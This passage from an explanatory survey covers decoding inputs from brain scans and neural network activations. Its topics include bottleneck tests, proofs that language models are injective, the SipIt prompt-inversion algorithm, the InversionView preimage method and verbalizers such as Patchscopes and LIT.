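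A reconstruction can be accurate even when the bottleneck is narrow. If a prior describes faces well, 50 numbers might be enough to reproduce a particular face accurately. Hallucination maps measure where a decoder's output is false, which bottleneck curves don't show because they measure only how much signal the decoder needs.

### A decoder for language

Mayo and colleagues also tested the language decoder of Tang and colleagues (2023), which produces text from fMRI scans of people listening to stories, imagining speech or watching films. The decoder applies Bayes' rule almost directly. A GPT language model serves as the prior by generating possible next words. A second model predicts the brain activity each candidate would evoke, and the decoder keeps the word whose predicted activity best matches the scan.

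The floor is high because the language model writes fluent English whatever the scan contains. With random input, the decoder scored about 0.18 on BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases, about 0.14 on METEOR, which also measures matching words, and about 0.79 on BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context. Its word error rate was about 1.1, meaning that correcting its output would take more word insertions, deletions and replacements than there are words in the original. Returning no text would give a slightly lower error rate of 1.

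The full decoder uses about 90,000 numbers from the whole brain. A bottleneck of 1,000 numbers kept 50% of its performance on BERTScore, 26% on BLEU and 20% on METEOR. These must be shares of the improvement over the floor, since half of any BERTScore would be well below 0.79. The effective dimension was only about 5 to 20.

This decoder's wider bottleneck does not show that it relies on more brain signal than Brain-Diffuser. The full decoder scores so close to the floor that small fluctuations in a score can change these percentages considerably, and Mayo and colleagues warn that the required width may be exaggerated.

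The ceiling also can't be measured directly, because the decoder doesn't predict latent features that one could replace with the true ones. *Open-vocabulary Auditory Neural Decoding Using fMRI-prompted LLM* (2024) provides a rough estimate from a different decoder on the same dataset. Given text instead of a scan, the best version of that decoder had a BERTScore of about 0.84. If that is a fair guide, the usable range is only about 0.05 wide.

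The prior's contribution is easier to see in the sample texts. In one test passage, the speaker says that two people went to college and envies a woman for her job washing dogs. For two of the three volunteers, the full decoder's text mentioned college and university, recovering some of the topic. For the third, the closest match was a computer science programme. With a bottleneck of one number, the text for two of the volunteers had the narrator crying in a bathroom, which is unrelated to the passage and looks like a stock story from the language model.

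Other language decoders have failed simpler tests. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) evaluates fMRIFlamingo, which feeds scans directly into a language model. When every scan was set to zero, its accuracy at ranking candidate texts stayed at about 43% and its word error rate at about 0.96. If anything, it performed slightly worse with the real scans. In *Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings* (2024), a linear decoder scored below the chance distribution on some measures for some volunteers.

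### Comparing the curves of different decoders

In *MoRE-Brain*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the bottleneck test on their own image decoder and two others, MindEye2 and MindBridge. MoRE-Brain's scores fell more sharply as the bottleneck narrowed, which the researchers take as a sign that it makes better use of the scans. It could also mean that MoRE-Brain encodes the same information less efficiently. If one decoder needs 500 numbers to convey what another conveys in 50, its scores will fall more sharply even if it extracts no more information from the scans.

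MindEye2's CLIP similarity was about 0.8 with random scans and hardly changed at any width. Wei and colleagues suggest that MindEye2 is strongly biased towards features that CLIP treats as plausible. The way the score is calculated may also contribute. Suppose the CLIP features of every picture consist of a shared part of length 2 and an individual part of length 1, which is at right angles to the shared part and to every other picture's individual part. Any two pictures then have a cosine similarity of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, even if they have nothing in common. MindEye2 can't be ignoring the scans altogether, because human raters preferred its reconstruction from the right scan 83% of the time for seen pictures. Subtracting the average features before computing the similarity would give a more informative curve.

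### Adding a bottleneck to a network layer

An auditor could apply the same test to a network by using an activation in place of the scan. They would train a linear map that reduces the activation to L numbers, together with the decoder, on pictures they already have. Shuffling the activations among the pictures would give the floor. If the decoder has a separate generator, using the true latent features would give the ceiling.

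This method should work better on AI models than on brains, because the auditor can compute as many activations as needed and they are usually free of noise. The auditor could also round each of the L numbers to one of 2ᵇ values, so that at most L × b bits get through, and then plot reconstruction quality against bits instead of dimensions. Dosovitskiy and Brox in effect tried b = 1 on AlexNet's FC6 layer when they replaced every number with either zero or a constant. Mayo and colleagues plan a related method for brain data.

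A curve of overall quality would not help much in auditing a protected attribute. The bottleneck learns to keep whatever most reduces the average error, so it may discard an attribute that affects only a few pixels, even though the activation retains it. An attribute with two values also takes at most one bit to encode, so it could pass through even the narrowest bottleneck. The auditor should train a bottleneck for the attribute itself and test it on cases where the prior alone would give the wrong answer, like the green bananas.

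No published study seems to vary a bottleneck between a network layer and a decoder of the original input. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026) comes close. It compresses the activations of VGGT, a vision transformer that estimates depth and camera position, and finds that latent vectors of only 8 numbers preserve most of VGGT's performance on these tasks. But the decoder rebuilds the activations rather than the picture, so the result doesn't show which visual details survive.

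Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, use the widths that networks already have. For each convolutional layer of nine image classifiers, they trained a linear decoder to recover the small patch of the layer's input that produced a given output. They measured

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

A decoder that ignores the activation and always returns the average patch scores 0, so this measure has a built-in floor. A new encoder of the same width, trained specifically to make the patches recoverable, provides an approximate ceiling.

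Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, R² fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last in seven of the nine networks. Width alone didn't explain the differences, since four layers of ResNet-50 that all reduce 1,152 numbers to 128 scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. A better predictor was the number of principal components needed to describe 98% of the variance in the patches, divided by the number of outputs. Where this ratio was below 1, the patches were almost fully recoverable at any depth.

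Layers with random weights also lost information, so some of the loss comes from a network's architecture rather than what it learned. The difference between trained and random weights varied across networks. R² measures recovery of each layer's immediate input, so it doesn't show how much of the original photograph remains. It also depends most on the directions in which patches vary most, so a layer could score well while losing a faint detail that matters to an auditor.

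## Recovering the exact text from a language model's states

Often only one text fits a language model's activations, unlike with pictures and brain scans, where several inputs fit the measurement and a prior was needed to choose among them. The model processes text as a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so one can try each token and see which produces the observed activation.

At each layer, a language model computes one activation, or hidden state, per token. Most current chatbots are decoder-only transformers, in which each state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that such a model is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give it different states at the last position.

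### Why two prompts almost never share a state

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and a network built only from real-analytic functions, which are smooth enough to match a power series near every point. This includes most standard components, but not ReLU, an activation function with a kink at zero. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian. Training must then consist of finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. The network also needs at least four numbers per state and one attention head per block, which every practical model has. (An attention head is the component that copies information from earlier positions.)

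"Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the initial weights. In an earlier example, an encoder that added two numbers turned both (3, 4) and (5, 2) into 7. Suppose it first multiplies the two numbers by random weights w₁ and w₂. The inputs now collide only if

3w₁ + 4w₂ = 5w₁ + 2w₂,

which means w₁ = w₂. If we plot w₁ against w₂, the weights that cause a collision form a single line. A line has no area, so a continuous random draw has zero probability of landing exactly on it. Someone could still set the weights equal by hand. In a language model, giving two tokens the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token at the network's input) would have the same effect.

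The proof extends this idea to a whole network. For two prompts s and s′, let D(θ) be the squared distance between their last states when the weights are θ. D is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they switch off the rest of the network and use different embeddings. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head to copy information from the first position where they differ. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the union of finitely many sets with no volume also has no volume, so a single random draw of weights separates all the prompts.

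Training doesn't undo this, because a gradient descent step can't move a positive probability onto the set of weights that cause collisions. The factor by which the step locally stretches or shrinks volume is also real-analytic, and it isn't zero when all the weights are zero, so it can be zero only on a set with no volume. The same argument applies to every later step.

The theorem covers gradient descent on random batches of data, but developers usually train language models with Adam, a variant that also uses running averages of past gradients. The theorem also gives no minimum distance between states. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.000001, the encoder in the example returns 7.000004 and 7.000002, which differ by only 0.000002.

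### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also looked for collisions in trained models, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They compared the last states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last, both far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

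Random prompts usually differ a lot, so this test could miss rare collisions. For a harder test, the researchers took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. They compared more than 343 billion pairs and again found no collisions. The closest pairs they inspected were nearly identical pieces of code that typically differed only in line breaks at the end.

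They also placed 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence, about a quick brown fox jumping over a lazy dog. The next word was always "dog", but the last states were all clearly different. The states therefore retained information about the passages even though that information didn't affect the predicted word.

### SipIt, token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues turn this result into an algorithm called SipIt. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer.

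In the paper's example, the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". The first state depends only on the first token, so SipIt runs a, b and c through the model separately and finds that a gives the observed state. The second state depends on the first two tokens. SipIt has already recovered the first, so it tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" and finds that "a b" matches.

This takes at most three tests per position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, SipIt needs at most T × V tests, whereas trying every possible prompt would take V^T. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, that is about a million tests instead of about 10⁹⁴. Methods such as those in *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) work from output text or probabilities instead of activations and lack this advantage.

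SipIt also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It adjusts a trial embedding to reduce the gap between the state it produces and the observed one, then tests the real tokens whose embeddings are closest to it. On 20-token prompts, this reduced the average time from 3,890 seconds to 28.

| Model | Test prompts | Tokens recovered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 prompts of 20 tokens, mostly sentences | 100% | 28 s |
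| GPT-2 | 50 Wikipedia prompts of 100 tokens | 100% | 129 s |
| GPT-2 | 50 random sequences of 100 tokens | 100% | 107 s |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 112 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 549 s |

Llama took longer than Mistral largely because its vocabulary is four times as large. In both models, SipIt tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average.

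### Why SipIt needs almost no prior

If only one prompt could have produced the observed states, Bayes' rule gives that prompt a posterior probability of 1 under any prior that allows it, however rare the prompt is. SipIt assumes that the input consists of tokens from the vocabulary and that the states came from this model, but it assumes nothing about which texts people write. Its perfect score on random tokens supports this, since a decoder that relied on knowledge of English would have done badly on them.

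The re-encoding check is also much stronger here than it was for the wrongly yellow banana, which passed. With text, only the correct token passes, as long as the tolerance is small enough. SipIt accepts a token if its state is within a distance ε of the observed one. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would give at that position. SipIt is guaranteed to find the right token if

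size of the error in the observed state ≤ ε < Δ/2.

With a larger tolerance, two tokens might both pass. SipIt would accept whichever it tried first, so the search order would act as a prior.

### Trained decoders and gradient searches

Earlier methods relied more on learned guesses. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes vec2text, a 2023 method that trains a model to correct a guessed text repeatedly so that its embedding, a single list of numbers summarising the whole passage, moves closer to the target embedding. Some phrases in the output may come from what the correcting model learned in training rather than from the target embedding.

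*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested both gradient searches and trained decoders on larger models. Its gradient search first finds input embeddings that reproduce the states, then looks for the nearest tokens. For deep layers, it considers only combinations of a set of basis vectors, which helps it avoid getting stuck. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dong and colleagues recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt, with a token-matching score (F1) of 86.88 out of 100. An earlier kind of gradient search had failed on deep layers, and these results show that the decoding method was at least partly responsible.

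If the recovered text was as long as the original, this score means that about 540 tokens didn't match. Semantic similarity was higher, at 95.19, but a text can be close in meaning and still name the wrong drug. Dong and colleagues' trained decoder, which treats inversion as translation from states into text, scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. It doesn't need the model's weights but needs training texts similar to the target, so the words it gets right are weaker evidence about the states than the words SipIt gets right.

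A July 2026 study by Słowikowski and Majewski shows how to detect a failed recovery without the original text. They tried to recover 10-token prompts from GPT-2's last-layer states, adjusting each token's embedding freely and choosing a real token only at the end. They then ran the chosen token through the model and measured the gap between the resulting state and the observed one. For correct recoveries, the total gap over the prompt was about 10⁻¹¹. A wrong token made the total jump, and it kept growing because every later state depended on the mistake. By the end of the prompt, the total gap was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones.

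Their standard search recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. A longer search, which checked up to 10,000 candidate tokens per position instead of 2,000, recovered 97.5%, although on a different number of prompts. Most failures therefore came from the search rather than from missing information. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all 100 and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 30.6 seconds for the longer search.

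Most errors were in common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, while names, digits and technical terms were usually correct. A decoder guessing from its knowledge of English would tend to show the opposite pattern, because "the" is easier to guess than a name. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of common words are crowded close to others, so a small search error is enough to select the wrong word.

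### When everything is retained

These results make "the model retained X" nearly uninformative when X is a property of the input text. If a state h determines the whole prompt x, then H(x|h) = 0, and any property that can be worked out from x can also be worked out from h. For example, a hiring model's state after reading a CV determines whether the CV mentions a women's football team, but also how many commas the CV contains.

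Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the model relies on the applicant's sex. The state would determine the whole CV whether or not the model relied on sex, so recovering the CV from it is no evidence either way. The theorem also applies to random weights before training, so injectivity can't show which features a model has learned to detect.

Invertibility also suggests an alternative explanation for the success of verbalizers, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words. A verbalizer may simply be recovering the prompt from those activations.

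Whether hidden states are retained still matters if a rule forbids keeping the text itself. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states should protect them as carefully as the original prompts. Their recovery results strongly support this for states at every position. The argument concerns text that a model is processing, not training data that may survive in its weights.

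The three main replies to the claim that states retain everything concern the precision of the numbers, the difference between one state and many, and the abilities of whoever reads the states.

### Limited precision

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two states that would differ in exact arithmetic can become identical after rounding. The last state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold at most 65,536 bits. Specifying an arbitrary token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,860 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states, and some prompts must share a state. Most of these prompts are gibberish, and ordinary text takes fewer bits per token, so this calculation doesn't show that two sensible documents of that length will collide.

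In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain assumptions about how the model represents position, repeating the last token once more changes the final state less and less as the prompt gets longer. If the state were simply the average of a prompt made of one 0 followed by many 1s, it would be about 0.99668 with 300 ones and 0.99669 with 301. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, both round to 0.99609.

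In their tests, Gemini 1.5 began to miss a single 0 at the end of a string of 1s when the string reached about 300 digits. A hint that the last digit might not be 1 helped considerably, which suggests that lost precision wasn't the only cause. *TIDE* (2026) found another example of states that are hard to distinguish. In a small Llama model, swapping certain similar tokens, such as numbers, barely changed the state through most layers.

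Deliberate noise can also prevent recovery. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) recovered 94% of short GPT-2 texts exactly from noise-free states at all positions, but none after adding noise that was largest where it affected predictions least. However, none of the 1,536 noise settings Bell tried on single states kept the model even moderately useful while making the prompts moderately hard to identify.

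Limited precision is therefore a good reason to doubt that the last state always determines the prompt, especially when the prompt is very long or repetitive, or the states are noisy. But SipIt recovered ordinary prompts from the states at every position, even in models with 4-bit weights, so limited precision is a weak objection in that setting.

### One state or all of them

The theorem concerns only the last state, but SipIt uses the states at every position. Bell mistakenly describes SipIt as working from a single state. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovering a prompt from its last state is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work.

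Recovering a prompt from the states at every position can succeed even if each state contains information about only one token. In a model without attention, each state depends only on its own token. SipIt would still recover the whole prompt, although the last state would contain nothing about the earlier tokens. Its success therefore doesn't show that a model has combined the tokens or carried information about them to later positions.

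This reply succeeds when an auditor wants to know what one state contains, for example because a classifier makes its decision from that state alone. It is less relevant when a chatbot writes an answer, because the model's attention heads can still read the states at all earlier positions, so information missing from the last state may still be available.

### Information that a limited reader can use

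The third reply is that information may be present but too difficult to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The message contains all the information in the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover it, but an ordinary reader can use almost none of that information.

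Their measure, V-information, depends on a set V of permitted prediction methods, such as all linear probes. For a property Y and a state h, it is

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|h).

H_V(Y) is the smallest average value of −log₂ p that a method in V can achieve without seeing the state, where p is the probability the method gives to the correct answer. H_V(Y|h) is the smallest average it can achieve when it can use the state. If half of all applicants are women, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, H_V(Y|h) is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The difference, about 0.85 bits, is the state's usable information about sex for a linear probe.

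A linear probe can score zero on a property that the state completely determines. Suppose the state contains two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and Y is whether they are equal. A linear probe can do no better than guess, so it gets 0 bits. A probe that can multiply the numbers gets the full 1 bit, because their product is 1 when they are equal and −1 otherwise.

If a later layer computes this product, the usable information for a linear probe rises from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues describe this as creating information through computation. *Data Checklist* (2024) clarifies that the computation only makes existing information easier to use, so it doesn't break the data-processing inequality. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) estimates usable information by training one model with the input and another with an empty input as a baseline.

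Of the three replies, this one best restores retention as a useful idea, because usable information can differ between properties, layers and models even when every state determines the whole prompt. For example, an auditor could find that a linear probe extracts 0.85 bits about an applicant's sex from one hiring model and 0.02 from another.

The result applies only to the method used to read the states. A low score for linear probes does not protect the text from someone who can run SipIt, and the model's own later layers are not limited to linear methods. If the score is high, an auditor would still need an intervention to test whether the model uses the property.

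## Listing the texts a language model treats alike

An auditor who measures usable information has to choose a property in advance. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, instead collect many texts that give a similar activation and look at what those texts have in common. They accept similar activations because a language model almost never gives two texts exactly the same last state, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved.

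### The ε-preimage

For a text with activation h, the ε-preimage is the set of all texts whose activations are within a distance ε of h:

B = { x ∈ X : D(f(x), h) ≤ ε }

Here X is the set of texts under consideration and D is a measure of distance. The encoder f can output the activation of a whole layer or of a single attention head. If every text in B has John as its subject, but the texts differ in all other ways, then by this definition the activation contains only the subject.

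The researcher chooses both D and ε. For their two smallest models, Huang and colleagues use

D = ‖f(x) − h‖ / ‖h‖

with ε = 0.1, so two activations count as alike if the difference between them is at most a tenth of the length of h. For GPT-2, they use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. GPT-2's activations have 768 numbers, and Euclidean distances in so many dimensions tend to be large. For one attention head, no sampled text was within a Euclidean distance of 0.1, although a threshold of 0.4 led to the same conclusion as a cosine distance of 0.1.

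There are too many possible texts to test every one, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder to propose likely members of B. The decoder is a small transformer that receives an activation, along with a label for the part of the model it came from, and learns to write the original text one token at a time. This training rewards only returning the original text, so they add noise to the activation and raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, to get more varied proposals. They then run every proposed text through the original model and measure how far its activation is from h. They also examine some of the rejected texts, because these show which changes to a text move the activation.

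### Counting letters

The clearest example is a two-layer transformer that Huang and colleagues trained to count letters. Given a string such as `vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:`, it predicts how many times the letter after the bar appears before the bar, in this case 8. It was right on 99.5% of test strings.

In the first layer, an attention head at the letter after the bar gathers information from earlier copies of that letter. An MLP, a block that processes each position separately, then transforms the result. For a string with seven a's, some strings with eight a's were only 0.065 away before the MLP, well inside the threshold. After the MLP, the closest displayed string with eight a's was 0.158 away. The activation therefore contained the letter and a rough count of it before the MLP, and an exact count afterward.

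In the second layer, an attention head at the colon copies this information from the letter. The table shows some of the decoder's proposals for that head's output on the string `muaummmm|m:`, where the correct answer is 5.

| Before the bar | Letter to count | True count | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| tmtqmmmm | m | 5 | 0.012 |
| zgzgzggzzgz | g | 5 | 0.041 |
| hhnmhhdh | h | 5 | 0.043 |
| mmmmmmaaaaa | a | 5 | 0.075 |
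| agogogggg | g | 6 | 0.124 |
| omommmomom | m | 6 | 0.129 |
| akmmuma | m | 3 | 0.316 |

The first four strings fall within the threshold. The letter being counted varies among them, but the count is always five. In omommmomom, the letter being counted is the same as in the original, but the count is six, which puts the string three times as far from the original as hhnmhhdh. At this threshold, the head's output preserves the count but not the letter, which the model no longer needs.

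Huang and colleagues checked this with activation patching, which means running the model on one string but replacing a chosen activation with the one from another string. They used pairs of strings that differed in a single character and therefore in their count. Replacing either the first-layer head's output at the letter or the second-layer head's output at the colon accounted for essentially the whole change in the model's answer. Once they had replaced one, replacing the other had almost no further effect, as expected if the second head passes on information from the first.

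A second patching experiment used pairs of strings that could differ in any way, including length. It showed that the model also uses position as a rough cue, since longer strings tend to have higher counts. The first experiment couldn't show this because the strings in each pair had the same length. A successful causal check therefore confirms only the part of the explanation that the chosen pairs can test.

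### Addition, names and facts

Another small transformer added three-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. When it was about to write the first digit of the answer, its activations contained the hundreds digits and whether the tens digits produced a carry, but no reliable information about a carry from the ones. That carry affects the first digit only if the tens digits add up to 9. All the model's mistakes were on such sums, where its accuracy was about 80%. This strongly supports the reading, because the decoder has no influence on which sums the original model gets wrong.

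The method also found information that inspecting attention patterns alone would not have revealed. One head attended almost entirely to an 8 in the tens place of one number, but the other number's tens digit was at least 4 in all the accepted samples. When the researchers wrote sums in which that second digit was smaller, those sums were far outside the threshold. The head would have attended to different tokens if the digit had been smaller, so its attention pattern carried information about a digit that received little attention.

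The test of InversionView on GPT-2 small used unfinished sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names and stop just before the other. If Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, the model should supply "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified 26 attention heads involved in this task, using experiments designed for each type of head. InversionView led to a different interpretation for only three of them. For one head, every accepted sentence kept "Justin" as the recipient. For another, the names varied but the repeated name always came first, so that head's output contained the order of the names but not the names themselves.

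The largest model Huang and colleagues studied was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. They examined 25 heads that help it recall facts, without trying to explain the whole computation. The accepted samples for one head all had some connection to Canada. These included York University, in Toronto, but not the University of York, in England. "U of York" was also accepted, which looked like a mistake by the model. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "U of York is located in", "Toronto" was the second most likely next word.

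### What the re-encoding check guarantees

The decoder only proposes texts, and the original model determines which ones pass, so every accepted text gives an activation within ε of the original, whatever prior the decoder learned. Since hhnmhhdh passes, for example, the activation can't determine the letter at that threshold, even if the decoder strongly favors some letters.

As with sampled images, a feature shared by all the accepted texts is weaker evidence, because the decoder may not have proposed texts that lack it. Suppose a decoder for a hiring model has learned from CVs in which nearly all the nurses are women. It might propose only women's CVs for a nurse's activation, and all of them might pass, although a man's CV would have passed too. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the activation contains the applicant's sex.

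Huang and colleagues argue that training discourages such gaps, since the decoder incurs a large loss on any kind of text to which it assigns very low probability. They tested this for eight activations of the addition model by calculating how likely the decoder was to generate each of the 810,000 possible sums. No sum close to the original received a disproportionately low probability. However, the decoder rarely generated some sums near the edge of the ε-preimage without extra noise or a higher temperature.

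Nobody can run such an exhaustive test on English text. In practice, an auditor can write a counterexample by hand, for instance by changing the nurse's CV to a man's, and measure its distance. Huang and colleagues report that their counterexamples always fell outside the threshold. Hand-written counterexamples are the best safeguard available, but they cover only the exceptions that the auditor thinks of.

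The choice of X can also hide information. The accepted samples for one GPT-2 head had almost nothing in common beyond their general format, in which a sentence has two names and repeats one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the head may recognise the format itself. Nearly all the decoder's training sentences had this format, so the samples could not show whether the head's output depended on it.

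### Choosing the threshold

Huang and colleagues set the threshold ε after looking at the samples, choosing a value at which the accepted texts share a recognisable idea. This is somewhat circular, since a researcher who expects a particular idea can adjust the threshold until it appears. They reply that different thresholds give more or less detailed versions of the same answer. For the string with five m's, the displayed samples within about 0.035 are all questions about m or t, so a smaller threshold would suggest that some information about the letter remains. The same displayed samples fall within any threshold between 0.075 and 0.124, so the conclusion about the count is fairly robust.

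A threshold that is too small can make an activation seem to contain information that the model doesn't use. For the sum 982 + 347, the closest samples for an activation at the plus sign all began with 98, suggesting that the activation contained the first two digits. But no two sums gave activations more than 0.0184 apart at that position, so a threshold of 0.1 accepts every possible sum. Replacing the activation with its average barely changed the model's answers, so the model made almost no use of the digits at that position, even though the activation did, strictly speaking, retain them.

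A large threshold can hide information that matters. Suppose a hiring model's activation is (10, 0.5) for a man's CV and (10, −0.5) for an otherwise identical woman's CV. The difference has length 1 and each activation has length about 10.01, so the relative distance is just under 0.1, and a threshold of 0.1 would count the two CVs as alike. Yet a later layer that uses only the second number could lead the model to accept one applicant and reject the other.

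One remedy is to measure distances within parts of the activation instead of over the whole. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) find suitable parts by rotating the activations and splitting them into subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible. InversionView can then examine each subspace separately.

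They tested the split on GPT-2 small by patching one subspace at a time. If a piece of information has its own subspace, most of the effect on it should come from patching that subspace. Their score for this concentration is 0 when the effect is spread evenly across subspaces and approaches 1 when it all comes from one. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random split. An auditor still has to choose a threshold within each subspace, but a large, irrelevant part of the activation can no longer hide a small, important one.

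### Longer texts and larger models

Proposing texts that pass becomes harder as models grow. During training, the share of the decoder's samples that passed was 89% for the addition model, 58% for GPT-2 small and 36% for GPT-2 XL. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, for Llama 3, how much a trained decoder can recover also depends on the layer.

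*InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) adds noise to the activations during training, so that the decoder learns to generate several texts that could have produced an activation instead of memorising one. On GPT-2 small's name task, this and a new decoder design reduced the average share of rejected samples from 10.2% to 3.5%. A low rejection rate doesn't show good coverage, though, because a decoder that always returned the original text would have no rejections.

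They also replace the sharp threshold with weights that can fall gradually with distance, and visual inspection with a score called the feature consistency rate. This is the probability that a sampled text has the same value of a chosen feature as the original. The score needs a baseline because texts can match by chance. In the banana example, two bananas chosen at random have the same colour 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so an activation with no information about colour would still score about 90%.

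Luo and colleagues applied the score to Gemma-2-2B as it translated words after seeing three examples. The prompts covered six equally common translation tasks, so chance agreement on the task is about 17%. The outputs of the attention layers began to show the task clearly around layer 13 and the word to translate around layer 16.

This matches the results of a patching experiment. One prompt might ask for the French for "lead" after several examples, and another might contain only "black". Copying the first prompt's state into the second at layers 13 to 15 tends to make the model answer "noir", the French for "black", so the state carries the task. Copying it at later layers tends to produce "plomb", the French for "lead".

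In the 2025 version of *InverseScope*, the method worked reliably only on texts of a few dozen tokens. The later conference version extends it to models with up to 14 billion parameters and to kinds of input the decoder had not seen in training.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-27B in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. Their generator first learns to recover texts from activations, then receives a reward for writing any text whose activation points in nearly the same direction as the target. The best of 64 generated texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to the target, compared with 0.60 for the best passage in a 10-million-token collection.

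The reward favours the single closest text and gives no credit for variety, which makes coverage worse. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the generator on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that finds directions in activations that often correspond to recognisable properties of text. For 6.5% of 512 features, none of 64 generated texts activated the feature. Failures were more common for features related to lists and tables (29%) than for those related to topics (0.1%). Another language model could write suitable texts after seeing examples from a corpus, so such texts do exist.

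The lack of variety also made the feature descriptions too narrow. Descriptions based on the generated texts matched only 38% of new passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real passages.

The generator sometimes states an idea that the original text only implies. One passage mentions a telegram, a ration book and letters that stopped coming, and a text generated from its activation mentions a war. Re-encoding the generated text can show that a text about war gives a similar activation, but not that the original activation specifically contains the idea of war. To test that, one could write a similar passage about a death from illness and measure whether its activation is farther from the original than the war text's is.

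## Describing activations in plain language

Verbalizers describe another model's activations in words. A description doesn't have to resemble the input, so it could in principle reveal a plan or a suspicion that appears nowhere in the text. But it is also harder to check, since there may be no original to compare it with. Verbalizers also have unusually strong priors because they have the general knowledge of a large language model, whereas an image decoder may have learned only things like the usual colour of bananas.

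### Asking questions about an activation

In Patchscopes, a 2024 method, a researcher gives the verbalizer a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and replaces one of the verbalizer's hidden states with an activation from the target, the model under study. The verbalizer then continues the prompt as if it had computed that state itself. The method needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target.

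Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) instead fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The training examples come from conversations where researchers already know the answer, for instance because an instruction set the assistant's topic. Activation oracles are also trained on other tasks, such as predicting the text around an activation, so that they can answer a wider range of questions.

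### Answering without the activation

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers reveal anything beyond the text the target has read. They used a benchmark of simple facts from earlier studies. For example, the target reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer must name the country's currency. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the text and the question, but no activation. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

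| Method | What it receives besides the question | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | The activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | The activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |

LIT did no better than the baseline on Llama 3 and worse on Ministral. The baseline does well because these models' weights already encode the fact that the United States uses the dollar. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering only "United States" from the activation and supplying "dollar" from its own weights.

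To test whether the questions could be answered by first reconstructing the input, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct the text from activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama 3. With the activations of all tokens, accuracy averaged 0.64 across the six kinds of fact, the same as LIT's. With only one token's activation, it was about 0.3 for the better of two reconstruction models. Patchscopes scored slightly higher, at 0.38, but the researchers inserted the activation at every layer of the verbalizer and accepted a correct answer from any of these attempts. With a single attempt from layer 15, Patchscopes scored about 0.1.

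These results show that the benchmark can't distinguish a verbalizer that extracts the target model's knowledge from one that extracts only the target's input. They don't prove that LIT works by recovering the input text.

### Facts that only one model knows

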